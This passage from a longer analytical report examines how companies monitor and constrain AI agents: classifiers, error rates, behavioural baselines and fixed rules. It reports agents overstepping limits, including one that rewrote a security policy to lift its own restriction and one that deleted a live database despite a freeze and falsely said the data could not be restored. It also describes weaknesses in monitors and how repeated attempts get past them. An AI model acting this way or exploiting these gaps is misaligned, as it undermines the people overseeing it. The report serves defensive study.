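When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real overreaching actions. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In that test, including the user's messages helped prevent false alarms but did not help catch more harmful actions.

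The classifier's instructions are to judge a command by what it would do, not how it is worded, and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. They also list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as sending internal data outside the company or disabling logs, with a few narrow exceptions. Because a model interprets these instructions, they belong to the probabilistic part of the system, even though they are written like rules. A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to any that look like an injection.

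### The fast stage and the reasoning stage

Careful reasoning about every action would be slow and expensive, so the classifier works in two stages. In the first stage, it gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Approved actions run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model examines the same input again and writes out its reasoning before it decides.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer method and not to work around the boundary. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's original design ended unattended runs at that point because there was no user to ask. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, which gives a persistent agent more chances to get past the classifier.

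Users can overrule some blocks by approving the action in the conversation, if they name the specific thing that makes it dangerous. They can also set limits, such as "don't push", which tells the agent not to send its changes to the shared repository. The classifier looks for these limits in the conversation each time it checks an action, so a limit can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

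### The invoice folder under auto mode

Suppose the clerk's agent runs in Claude Code with the invoice folder as its project folder, so it can read the invoices without approval. The detector may spot the planted instruction, and the agent may ignore it even if the detector doesn't. If the agent tries to mail the ledger out, the classifier receives a request about an invoice total and a tool call that sends a ledger to an outside address. It can detect the mismatch without reading the invoice. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve data theft.

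Deletion is a harder case. The default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and the clerk's request to "tidy" the folder does not mention deletion. But the classifier might treat the request as consent because it does ask for changes to the folder. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier took this to cover overwriting the repository's history.

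The agent could also ruin an invoice by overwriting it with its editing tool, and nothing in auto mode would judge whether the clerk wanted that. Auto mode exempts edits inside the project folder from the classifier because programmers can review and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. An accounts folder may not have version control.

### What the March 2026 figures show

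In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for each stage. It measured them on 10,000 ordinary tool calls and 52 overreaching actions from its employees' sessions, and on 1,000 synthetic data-theft attempts.

| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Synthetic thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

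The reasoning stage reviews only what the fast stage has flagged, so it can release actions but cannot catch new ones. Adding it can therefore only lower the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate. The fast stage flagged about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls, and the reasoning stage released about 810 of those. The fast stage missed 18 of the 1,000 thefts, and the reasoning stage released another 39. The reasoning stage thus removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also released 4% of the thefts and about 11% of the overreach cases that the fast stage had caught.

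The 17% figure is quite uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses out of 52. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

That interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set omits harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the fast stage, and classifiers usually do better on cases they were tuned on than on new ones. The interval for thefts is narrower, at about 4% to 7%, but the thefts were artificial.

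Later tests produced different miss rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo had withheld some of its attacks from Anthropic, which makes the improvement more credible. In Anthropic's study of human reviewers, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands, and the reviewers did far worse. Each miss rate depends on the cases tested, so none of them describes auto mode in general.

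### Why most alarms can be false

A company that knows both error rates still cannot say how many of its alarms will be real. That also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all actions that are unacceptable. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, an assumed figure, and that auto mode reviews a million actions. Of the 100 harmful ones, it catches 83 and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the other 999,900, which makes about 4,000 false alarms. Only about 2% of its alarms are real. In general, for a base rate *b*:

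share of alarms that are real = *b*(1 − FNR) ÷ [*b*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *b*)FPR]

Here FNR is the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. With auto mode's two error rates held fixed, the result changes greatly with the base rate:

| Harmful actions | Caught per million | Missed per million | False alarms per million | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | about 4,000 | 2% |
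| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | about 4,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | about 4,000 | 68% |

It can be acceptable for only 2% of alarms to be real if false alarms take little effort to handle. In auto mode, a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once. If an analyst had to spend five minutes on each, 4,000 false alarms would take 333 hours, and an analyst who has dismissed 48 false alarms for every real one may dismiss the real one too.

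Lasso Security's *Intent Security for Agentic Anomalies* advertises a "99.83% threat detection accuracy rate" for Intent Deputy, but describes no test set and does not separate misses from false alarms. If accuracy has its usual meaning, the share of all verdicts that are correct, the product makes 1,700 errors per million verdicts. If 100 of those million actions were harmful, it could miss all of them, raise 1,600 false alarms and still be 99.83% accurate. A control that allowed every action would make only 100 errors and be 99.99% accurate.

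Lasso may instead mean that the product detects 99.83% of threats. It would then catch practically all 100 harmful actions, but a buyer would still not know how many harmless actions it blocks. If the 0.07% false positive rate that Lasso claims elsewhere also held, the product would raise about 700 false alarms per million actions, and about one alarm in eight would be real. That would be much better than auto mode's result, but a buyer would need to know whether the two rates came from the same test at the same settings.

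### Repeated attempts

If each of an attacker's *n* attempts independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

An attack with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a success rate of roughly 0.1% for single prompt-injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. These figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan and describe the model's own resistance, not auto mode's.

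Rounding alone could explain the difference, since a true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give 5.4% after 100 attempts. The difference could also arise because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose the attacker has a 1% chance per attempt in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the rest. The average is still 0.1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 6.3% of scenarios, because attempts on the other nine never succeed. Adaptation has the opposite effect, since an attacker who learns from failures can improve with each attempt. The formula therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on a real attacker's success rate.

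Measured rates for other Claude models have also stayed below the formula:

| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
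| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5. VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6 and reports that the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a model's injection rate can evidently depend heavily on the setting. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

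The single-attempt rates don't show that Opus 4.8 was easier to attack than Opus 4.7, because the two models were tested on different benchmarks. TechFeed reports that a new benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, replaced the one used for Opus 4.7 because Claude models had nearly stopped failing the old one. Comparing companies is even harder. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how injection success grew with repeated attempts.

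Anthropic also commissioned an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode itself. It ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models, and none of the attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode blocks attacks, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks off. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which is the most auto mode could have prevented.

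The attacks in that test had been optimised against Opus 4.7, not against auto mode or the models under test. Because the ten runs of each scenario resemble one another, the test is closer to 72 trials than to 720. Even with no successes in 72 scenarios, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, asked for more independent confirmation. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a researcher named Rehberger reported later in August success rates of 60–80% against Opus 5 in auto mode, on a few runs each.

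Repeated attempts matter even without an attacker. An overreaching agent gets three attempts before auto mode escalates to the user, and if each had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a blocked agent often changes course and the classifier may block similar attempts for the same reason. False alarms also accumulate. At a rate of 0.4% per action, about a third of harmless sessions with 100 reviewed actions would include at least one.

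### Harm that the text does not show

Checking an action against the request works only if the request is trustworthy. In February 2026, before auto mode's launch, a member of Anthropic's red team persuaded an employee to run a malicious prompt in Claude Code. In 25 runs of that prompt, Claude sent credentials to an outside address 24 times. Because the instruction came in the user's own message, a classifier would have found that the action matched the request. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment, such as blocking the outgoing connection, would have stopped the attack.

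A classifier can also misjudge an action because the harm comes from a program that the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for deleting old build files. The command deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file that isn't named in the command.

To measure the problem, they built 102 tasks in which a seemingly harmless tool deleted or overwrote a protected file. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a tool that was actually harmless. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so they tested Anthropic's design but not the product it ships. The hidden harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step. On a second benchmark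 of 682 tasks, which covered a wider range of harms, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%.

Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It then gives a language model a short report of what the command did, such as the files it changed and the connections it attempted. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and otherwise restores the earlier copy. Replacing auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the other benchmark.

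Wu and colleagues also tested Caper's language model with the whole conversation but no report. Harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, the figures were 7.8% and 1.0%. Without the report's evidence about the tools, the model could prevent harm only by also blocking many harmless commands.

Caper covers only shell commands and cannot undo an email, so it keeps its test environment offline. Neither benchmark included an attacker who hides the harm until the trial run is over. If a script called "tidy" deleted the clerk's invoices, Caper would report the deletion, but the language model would still have to decide whether the clerk had wanted it.

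### Does the action serve the task?

Another approach compares each step with the user's task. *The Task Shield* (2024) uses a language model to extract the instructions an agent encounters and score whether each contributes to the user's goals. Mailing out the ledger doesn't help total invoices or tidy a folder, so it should fail. Deleting the invoices might pass, because it could count as tidying the folder. Auto mode's instructions are stricter because they require that the user authorised the action, not just that it relates to the goal.

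*The Task Shield* acknowledges that its dependence on a language model leaves it open to adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and co-authors used adaptive attacks against 12 defences of the time. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero.

Later systems use the task to set limits before the agent starts work. DRIFT predicts the sequence of steps the task should need and judges each action against it, while Progent writes a list of allowed and forbidden tool calls. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how these limits affect the share of tasks completed. With no defence and no attack, an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, completed 46.7% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 18.3% under DRIFT and 6.7% under Progent. The problem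 is that a plan made from the clerk's message alone could not allow for a note in the invoice folder saying that finance wanted disputed invoices left out of the total.

Ma and colleagues' own system uses a language model for a smaller part of the job. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the model uses the request to select which sources may supply each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of an email. A fixed program then checks every call against those selections. In the same benchmark, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time. Paraphrasing an injected instruction does not help the attacker, because the program checks where a value came from, not how the instruction was worded. But if the model misreads the request, the program will enforce the wrong limits.

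Classifiers that predict which permissions a task requires involve a similar tradeoff between withholding necessary permissions and granting unnecessary ones. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), RoBERTa-large, a small trained classifier, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, a general-purpose model given a few examples, did so in 11%, but left the agents with more risk from permissions they did not need.

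### Checking actions against a company's policy

A company can supply some of the limits that its users leave unsaid by writing them into a policy. It can put the policy in the agent's prompt, or have a separate classifier, called a guard, check each tool call against it. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent, using rules such as a $500 limit on transfers. Half the test requests led towards a violation, always through a tool that the agent was allowed to use, so a list of forbidden tools would not have prevented it. The guard was a smaller open model that the researchers trained over ten rounds on examples of compliant and violating calls.

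| | Violations in familiar scenarios | Violations in new scenarios | Harmless requests refused or blocked (familiar / new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 without the policy | 98.5% | 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Trained guard | 8.2% | 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

The first row is unsurprising because the agent did not know the rules and the requests called for it to break them. Putting the policy in the prompt prevented most violations, and the trained guard prevented even more while blocking fewer harmless requests. Training the guard gave only a modest advantage. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a guard with no special training, let through 10.5% of violations in familiar scenarios, slightly more than the trained guard, and blocked 5.2% of harmless requests, slightly fewer than the trained guard. The tests included no attacks adapted to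 the guard.

Half of the test requests were violations, which is far more than most companies would see. If only one request in 100 led to a violation, about 11% of the requests the guard blocked would be real violations, based on its error rates for familiar scenarios. Long tasks also make false alarms more likely. On a different benchmark, whose tasks averaged about 15 calls, the guard blocked something in 12 of 18 harmless tasks. A false alarm rate of 7% per call would be enough to produce that result.

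Many of these policies do not need a trained model. A few lines of code can check a transfer against a $500 limit correctly every time, and Shang and colleagues used such programs to check their test cases. They note that a company can use complete checks of this kind directly, and they intend the guard for policies that nobody has turned into code. They did not compare the guard with a complete set of coded rules.

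## Behavioural baselines as a substitute for intent

Classifiers such as auto mode compare an action with the request behind it, so they struggle when the request is vague or fraudulent. Monitoring software that uses a behavioural baseline does not need the request, because it compares new activity only with the agent's own past. This comparison can show that an action is unusual, but not whether it is harmful.

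### Tracing actions to an agent

The first step is to collect records. Security software on a computer can log each program that starts, the files it changes and the connections it opens. A gateway, or the agent software itself, can log each tool call with its arguments. A company needs both kinds. Security software may record an email only as an encrypted connection, while the tool-call log includes the recipient. The log entry for a tool call that runs a script may not show which files the script deletes.

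The next step is to work out whether the user or the agent acted. Most default logs don't distinguish them. The clerk's agent uses the clerk's account and credentials, so the entry for a deleted invoice carries the clerk's name even if the agent deleted it. Endpoint software can often tell the two apart with the *process tree*, the operating system's record of which program started each running program, because an investigator can follow the chain back from any program. Zaitsev gave VentureBeat the example of Chrome. If the user opened it, the chain leads back to the desktop, but if an application such as Claude Cowork opened it, an agent is in control.

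The chain breaks when an agent arranges for something to happen later. Suppose the clerk's agent writes a clean-up script and schedules it for midnight. The system's scheduler starts the script, so the agent is not among the script's ancestors. *AgentSight* (2025) links an agent's actions to its exchanges with the model by capturing both the content of the encrypted traffic and the requests that programs make to the operating system. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentSight still fails on delayed actions like the midnight script. The tool it presents labels each exchange with the model and passes that label to the processes and files the exchange affects. The label on the script file would then connect the midnight deletions to the conversation that caused them. The paper reports an average overhead below 8%.

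Better tracing does not reveal what the user wanted. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also follows the links between processes and files, but its records do not capture what the prompts meant. An investigator could use them to establish that the agent's script deleted the invoices, but not that the clerk had only asked the agent to tidy a folder.

Process structure alone may not even establish that a program is an agent. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe an agent's *behavioural twin*, which is the same program with the same pattern of commands and connections, except that it contacts an ordinary web service instead of a language model. They ran 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads on one Windows workstation, five times each. Two rules that looked only at processes and connections flagged every twin. Because their own detector also checked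 whether the remote service was a known provider of language models, it flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs. It scans periodically, so it caught an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three. The test was small and did not assess whether the agents did harm.

### Scoring the invoice session

Once the records can be traced to a particular agent, software can build the baseline. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, by an executive at the security vendor Exabeam, recommends recording the applications an agent uses, the interfaces it calls, the data it reads or changes, the business processes it supports and the privileges it normally exercises. A simple baseline might be a count of how often each action follows another.

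New activity then needs a score. One standard choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the baseline gives to the sequence of actions:

score = −log<sub>2</sub> P(action 1) − log<sub>2</sub> P(action 2 | action 1) − … − log<sub>2</sub> P(action *n* | action *n* − 1)

Here P(action 2 | action 1) is the share of past cases in which action 2 followed action 1. An action that always happens at that point adds nothing to the score, one that happens half the time adds 1, and one that happens one time in 1,000 adds about 10.

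Suppose the clerk's agent has handled the invoice folder many times. It always lists the folder first. It then reads the invoices 98% of the time, and after that it emails the total to finance 95% of the time. Its tidying has matched the clerk's assumed habits in the earlier example, with deletion in about 60% of sessions, sorting in 30% and archiving in 10%. An action that has never occurred at a given point gets a nominal probability of 0.1%, because a probability of zero would make the score infinite.

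| Session | Score | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads invoices, emails finance, deletes invoices | 0.8 | Yes, if the clerk wanted to keep them this time |
| Reads invoices, emails finance, sorts them | 1.8 | No |
| Reads invoices, emails finance, archives them | 3.4 | No |
| Reads invoices, opens the ledger, emails it to an outside address | 20.0 | Yes |
| Reads invoices, converts them to PDF, emails them to the outside auditor at the clerk's request | 20.0 | No |

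If the company sets the alarm threshold at 8, the software catches the theft of the ledger but misses the deletion, and it also flags the clerk's new and legitimate request. A threshold low enough to catch the deletion would also flag the sorting and the archiving, because both are rarer than the deletion. The figures are invented, but whenever a harmful session scores below harmless ones, no threshold can catch it without flagging them too.

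The result also depends on what the records include. If they say "sent an email" but omit the recipient, the message to the outside address looks much like the weekly message to finance. Long sessions cause a different problem because every extra action can add to the score. Developers may divide the score by the number of actions or look for the least likely step instead.

A more elaborate monitor predicts each step and accumulates the errors. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained such monitors only on healthy runs. After each step, the monitor updates a running total:

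new total = max(0, old total + surprise − allowance)

Surprise measures how far a step was from the prediction, on a scale set by healthy runs. With an allowance of 0.5, a step with a surprise of 1 adds 0.5 to the total, and ten such steps in a row add 5. This lets the monitor detect slow drift even when no single step looks strange. Dubey kept separate totals for the content of the agent's output, the model's uncertainty about its words and the agent's actions, and used the highest of the three so that averaging would not hide a change in one.

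He then set the threshold using healthy runs he had held out. For a false alarm budget of 5%, the threshold is the score that only 5% of those runs exceed. The method requires no examples of attacks, but the false alarm rate stays within the budget only while new healthy runs resemble the old ones.

### Unusual but harmless, harmful but routine

Canale and Soulis's argument about twins also applies to intent, because a deletion can leave the same record whether or not the clerk wanted it. Let β(*a*) be everything the records contain about an action *a*. If β(*a*) = β(*b*), any detector *f* that uses only those records must give *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). More detailed records would make exact twins rarer, but they still would not contain the clerk's unstated wish to keep the invoices.

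Attackers can also achieve their aims through an agent's ordinary actions. In *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, Vissers describes an email assistant that forwards invoices to the finance department. His company, Blue41, which sells behavioural detection, found that an attacker could get a message forwarded by writing "trusted seller" and "invoice" into it as tags. A text filter did not flag the tags. Vissers presents behavioural profiling as the answer, since it can detect unfamiliar tool calls or unusual transfers. But if the attacker only wants a fake invoice to reach finance, the assistant forwards it just as it would a genuine one. To detect the fake, a baseline would have to include something else about the message, such as the sender's history.

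The two incidents that CrowdStrike's George Kurtz described in March 2026 show why it matters what the baseline covers. In the first, according to VentureBeat, a chief executive's AI agent at a Fortune 50 company lacked the permission it needed to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. Its credentials passed every identity check, and the company noticed the change by accident.

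A baseline might well have flagged this edit. An executive's assistant probably does not edit security policies often, so a first edit would get a high score if the software logged changes to that file and had enough history for the agent. If the agent regularly maintained policies, the edit could have looked routine. The account also does not explain how an agent that lacked a permission could change the policy that withheld it. The agent must have had write access to the policy, and a company that knew this could have removed that access without a baseline.

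In the second incident, 100 agents worked together in Slack. One found a code defect and posted about it, and the twelfth agent committed a fix. No human had approved the handover, and the team learned of it afterwards. A baseline for the twelfth agent alone might have found nothing, since committing code may have been its normal job. Process-tree attribution would not have helped much either, because a Slack message does not make one agent the parent of another. Software would have had to connect the message to the commit and recognise this kind of handover as new, which it would not have been if the agents passed work around every day. The fault was the missing approval, and the report does not mention any damage from the fix.

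These accounts come from a vendor that sells monitoring, and neither company has been named. The incidents are evidence that authorised agents can do unwanted things, but without the logs, outsiders cannot check whether a baseline would have caught or stopped them. At the time, VentureBeat found no ready-made baseline for agents among the products announced at the conference. Besides CrowdStrike's later product, Microsoft had a feature called Dynamic Agent Risk in preview by November 2026. Microsoft's partner Darktrace says the feature combines identity, data, device, cloud and network signals to judge whether an agent is drifting from its task.

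### Why agents are hard to baseline

Software that monitors employees relies on their habits. A clerk works similar hours each day, uses a few applications and usually logs in from the same places. Fixed software is even easier to monitor, because the same program tends to repeat the same operations. An agent may work all night and contact dozens of services within seconds, as TechRadar points out, so neither the hour nor the volume is suspicious in itself. A new prompt can also switch an agent from adding up invoices to preparing an audit.

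Many agents also have little history. Rittenhouse, Johnson and their co-authors, in guidance summarised by Help Net Security, advise companies to collect at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules, starting with the riskiest agents. Those agents are already running during that month. An agent that totals invoices once a week would complete about four sessions in 30 days. If none of the four included a deletion, half of its normal sessions could still include one, since the chance of seeing none in four would then be about 6%. To estimate the score that only 1% of healthy sessions exceed, the company would want well over 100 sessions, or more than two years of weekly work.

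Pooling records from many clerks' agents would supply more data, but it would make an action look normal for one clerk simply because others often request it. If an agent deletes invoices against the clerk's wishes throughout the month-long learning period and nobody notices, the baseline will treat deletion as normal.

A change of model can invalidate even a long behavioural history. Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents that used one small open model, then applied it to agents that used a different model for a matching set of tasks. The monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Recalibration on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885. Monitoring can therefore still work after a model update if the company rebuilds the baseline, but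 this takes time. If a supplier replaced the model every 90 days and each new baseline took 30 days, the company would lack a settled baseline for a third of the year.

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) reports a similar drop for detectors trained on labelled examples. The study used 1,198 records of agents running on six models, half of them with simulated backdoors, which are hidden malicious behaviours triggered by certain inputs. Detectors were 92.7% accurate on the model they were trained on and 49.2% accurate on the others. Timing varied most between models, while the order and structure of actions were more stable. A detector trained on all six models, with the model's name as an extra input, was 90.6% accurate. This helps a company that uses several known models, but it does not show how well the detector would work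 on a model released later.

Computer security researchers met many of these difficulties before language-model agents existed. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had published so much on anomaly detection for networks while operators seldom relied on it. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful novelty. Treating everything unfamiliar as an attack requires assuming that the training data covers all normal activity. They called this a closed world assumption, and it does not hold for real networks.

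A behavioural baseline is poorly suited to a general-purpose agent, because each new request can produce legitimate activity that has not been recorded before. A baseline should work better for an agent that does one narrow job. However, it is also easiest to write a list of permitted actions for such an agent, so a baseline is often least needed there.

Sommer and Paxson also described a *semantic gap* between finding an anomaly and explaining what it means to the people who must act on it. In the invoice folder example, an analyst can't tell from an alarm about the auditor's email that the clerk asked for it. But an agent's behaviour is usually easier to interpret than network traffic, because the analyst can read the prompt and the tool calls, or ask the clerk.

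The warning about the consequences of errors also applies to agents, but the consequences vary more. A false alarm might only make an agent ask its user an unnecessary question, or it might halt a payroll run. The concern about evaluation applies strongly, since companies rarely publish logs of real agents and researchers mostly work with simulated attacks.

### What the published tests found

Dubey's study is the most direct test of a baseline, because his main monitor learned only from healthy runs. The study covered 2,823 runs across 25 data sets. Most failures were faults he injected, such as corrupted documents or broken tools. Across nine sets of live runs, the monitor caught 48–100% of agents stuck in loops and 17–100% of cascading tool errors. It caught 66–86% of goal drift cases in four of the five sets that contained them, but at most 20% of cases in which the agent received the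 wrong document.

The monitor ranked a small set of failures that arose without injection no better than chance, and it flagged 36% of healthy runs even after an attempt to recalibrate it for the new conditions. On an outside benchmark of 1,882 runs, its AUROC was 0.745, but it detected only 4.8% of failures with a false alarm budget of 5%. Most of the failed runs in the benchmark ended within three steps of the first mistake, which left little time for small deviations to add up.

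Dubey also compared the monitor with a fixed program that recalculated an agent's stated total from its tool results. On the same runs, the program caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 17% of healthy runs. With a second check that the agent had made every required call, the program caught 96%. This comparison favours tasks whose answer a program can check, such as an invoice total. Dubey worked alone and mainly used small open models, so his rates may not hold for larger agents in companies.

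Other researchers trained detectors on labelled attacks, which provide information that a baseline lacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) used 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. With only the tool names, response lengths and a crude fingerprint of the arguments, the detector had an AUROC of 0.64. Adding the contents of the arguments and responses raised this to 0.92, with a false positive rate of 10.7% and a false negative rate of 23.1%. In one test, it missed 63% of attacks that changed only the arguments, such as swapping one file path for another.

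Records of which tools an agent used are therefore weak evidence on their own. Adding the contents of the tool calls helps, but an attacker may have written some of that text. All the attacked sessions in Zavrak's data came from one model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the detector may also have learned to recognise that model's style.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined how researchers test these detectors. In 11 evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the test samples, far more than most companies would see, and only one evaluation included adaptive attackers. For example, *TraceAegis* (2025), which checks agents against learned patterns of stable behaviour, used about equal numbers of normal and anomalous runs. Abbasi and colleagues also tested their own detectors on a benchmark of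 synthetic sessions and calculated how many alarms would be real if only 2% of sessions were attacks.

| Detector | Hijacked sessions missed | Harmless sessions flagged | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of tool use and behaviour | 22.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network that follows the order of tool calls | 31.8% | 4.5% | 23.8% |

The first detector flagged 11.8% of plainly harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell apart from attacks. A company whose agents do varied work might see more of these. Zavrak reports a higher false positive rate, 66.7%, from another study, *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026), whose detector was trained on synthetic records.

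New tools also raised the neural network's false positive rate. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all known tools, the rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some names at random during training kept it at 5–7%, but the detector still became worse at ranking attacks above harmless sessions.

They found no such fix for a change of benchmark. Detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another, even though the same designs worked when trained on the second. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, had an AUROC of about 0.93 on the second benchmark with no training on either. Meta had already tested AlignmentCheck on that benchmark, so the score may be inflated. Still, it suggests that checking actions against the user's request transfers to new tools and tasks better than learned patterns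 of behaviour do.

These studies all used benchmarks or laboratory agents. The available claims about baselines for agents in production come from vendors, and they don't include measured rates of both false alarms and missed harmful events. Darktrace, for example, advertises that it reduces billions of signals at a large enterprise to as few as 20 investigations that need a person. That figure covers the whole enterprise, not just its agents, and the company does not report how many harmful events were among the signals it set aside.

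### Where a baseline helps

A baseline can still reveal harm that nobody thought to forbid. Darktrace gives the example of an agent that normally reads Salesforce customer records during US business hours, then starts listing the contents of SharePoint, a document store, and opening unusual outside connections. The agent's credentials may permit every step, but the change deserves attention whether the cause is an attacker, a faulty update or a new assignment that nobody told the security team about.

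The software also does not need access to the model's reasoning or internals. Removing the model's word probabilities from Dubey's main monitor did not change its AUROC on four data sets, so a company could use a similar monitor with a model it can access only through a supplier's interface. The monitor processed each step in under a millisecond, much faster than having a second language model review it.

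An alarm can prevent harm only if it arrives before the harmful step. Zavrak's detector and those of Abbasi and colleagues examine sessions after they end, so even a perfect verdict would come after the agent had emailed the ledger. *TrajAD* (2026) checks an agent while it works and halts it before the next step, but the step that raised the alarm has already happened. That may be enough in the invoice folder example, because with a threshold of 8, opening the ledger already brings the score to 10, and stopping the agent there would prevent the email. If the email were the first unusual step, the alarm would come too late unless a gateway held the call until the software had scored it.

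False alarms do more harm when the system holds or stops actions, because they interrupt work. Carignan therefore recommends narrow responses, such as blocking one connection or one transfer while the agent's other work continues. Rittenhouse, Johnson and their co-authors go further, proposing circuit breakers that suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. In the example, either response would also stop the clerk's legitimate email to the auditor until someone approved it.

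Late detection is more useful when the company can reverse the damage. When Dubey restarted flagged runs from their last fact-gathering step, he recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% when he simply retried them. Records from before the alarm can also help investigators reverse damage. If they include the process tree, the tool calls and the prompts, the accounts department can find out which invoices the agent deleted, when, and what the clerk had asked for, and then restore the files from a backup. The department can also use these records to find out where the ledger went, but not to get it back.

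## Fixed rules enforced outside the model

The company can use a reference monitor to keep the ledger from leaving. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force and set three conditions. The monitor must check every action, the programs it supervises must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to examine and test completely.

A rule written in a prompt meets none of these conditions. The model might not follow it, and nobody can confirm that it will by examining its billions of parameters.

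In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his account, he had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. It also reported that he could not restore the data, though he later did. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent that can reach only a development database cannot delete the live one, even if it ignores instructions.

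### Four checks on one email

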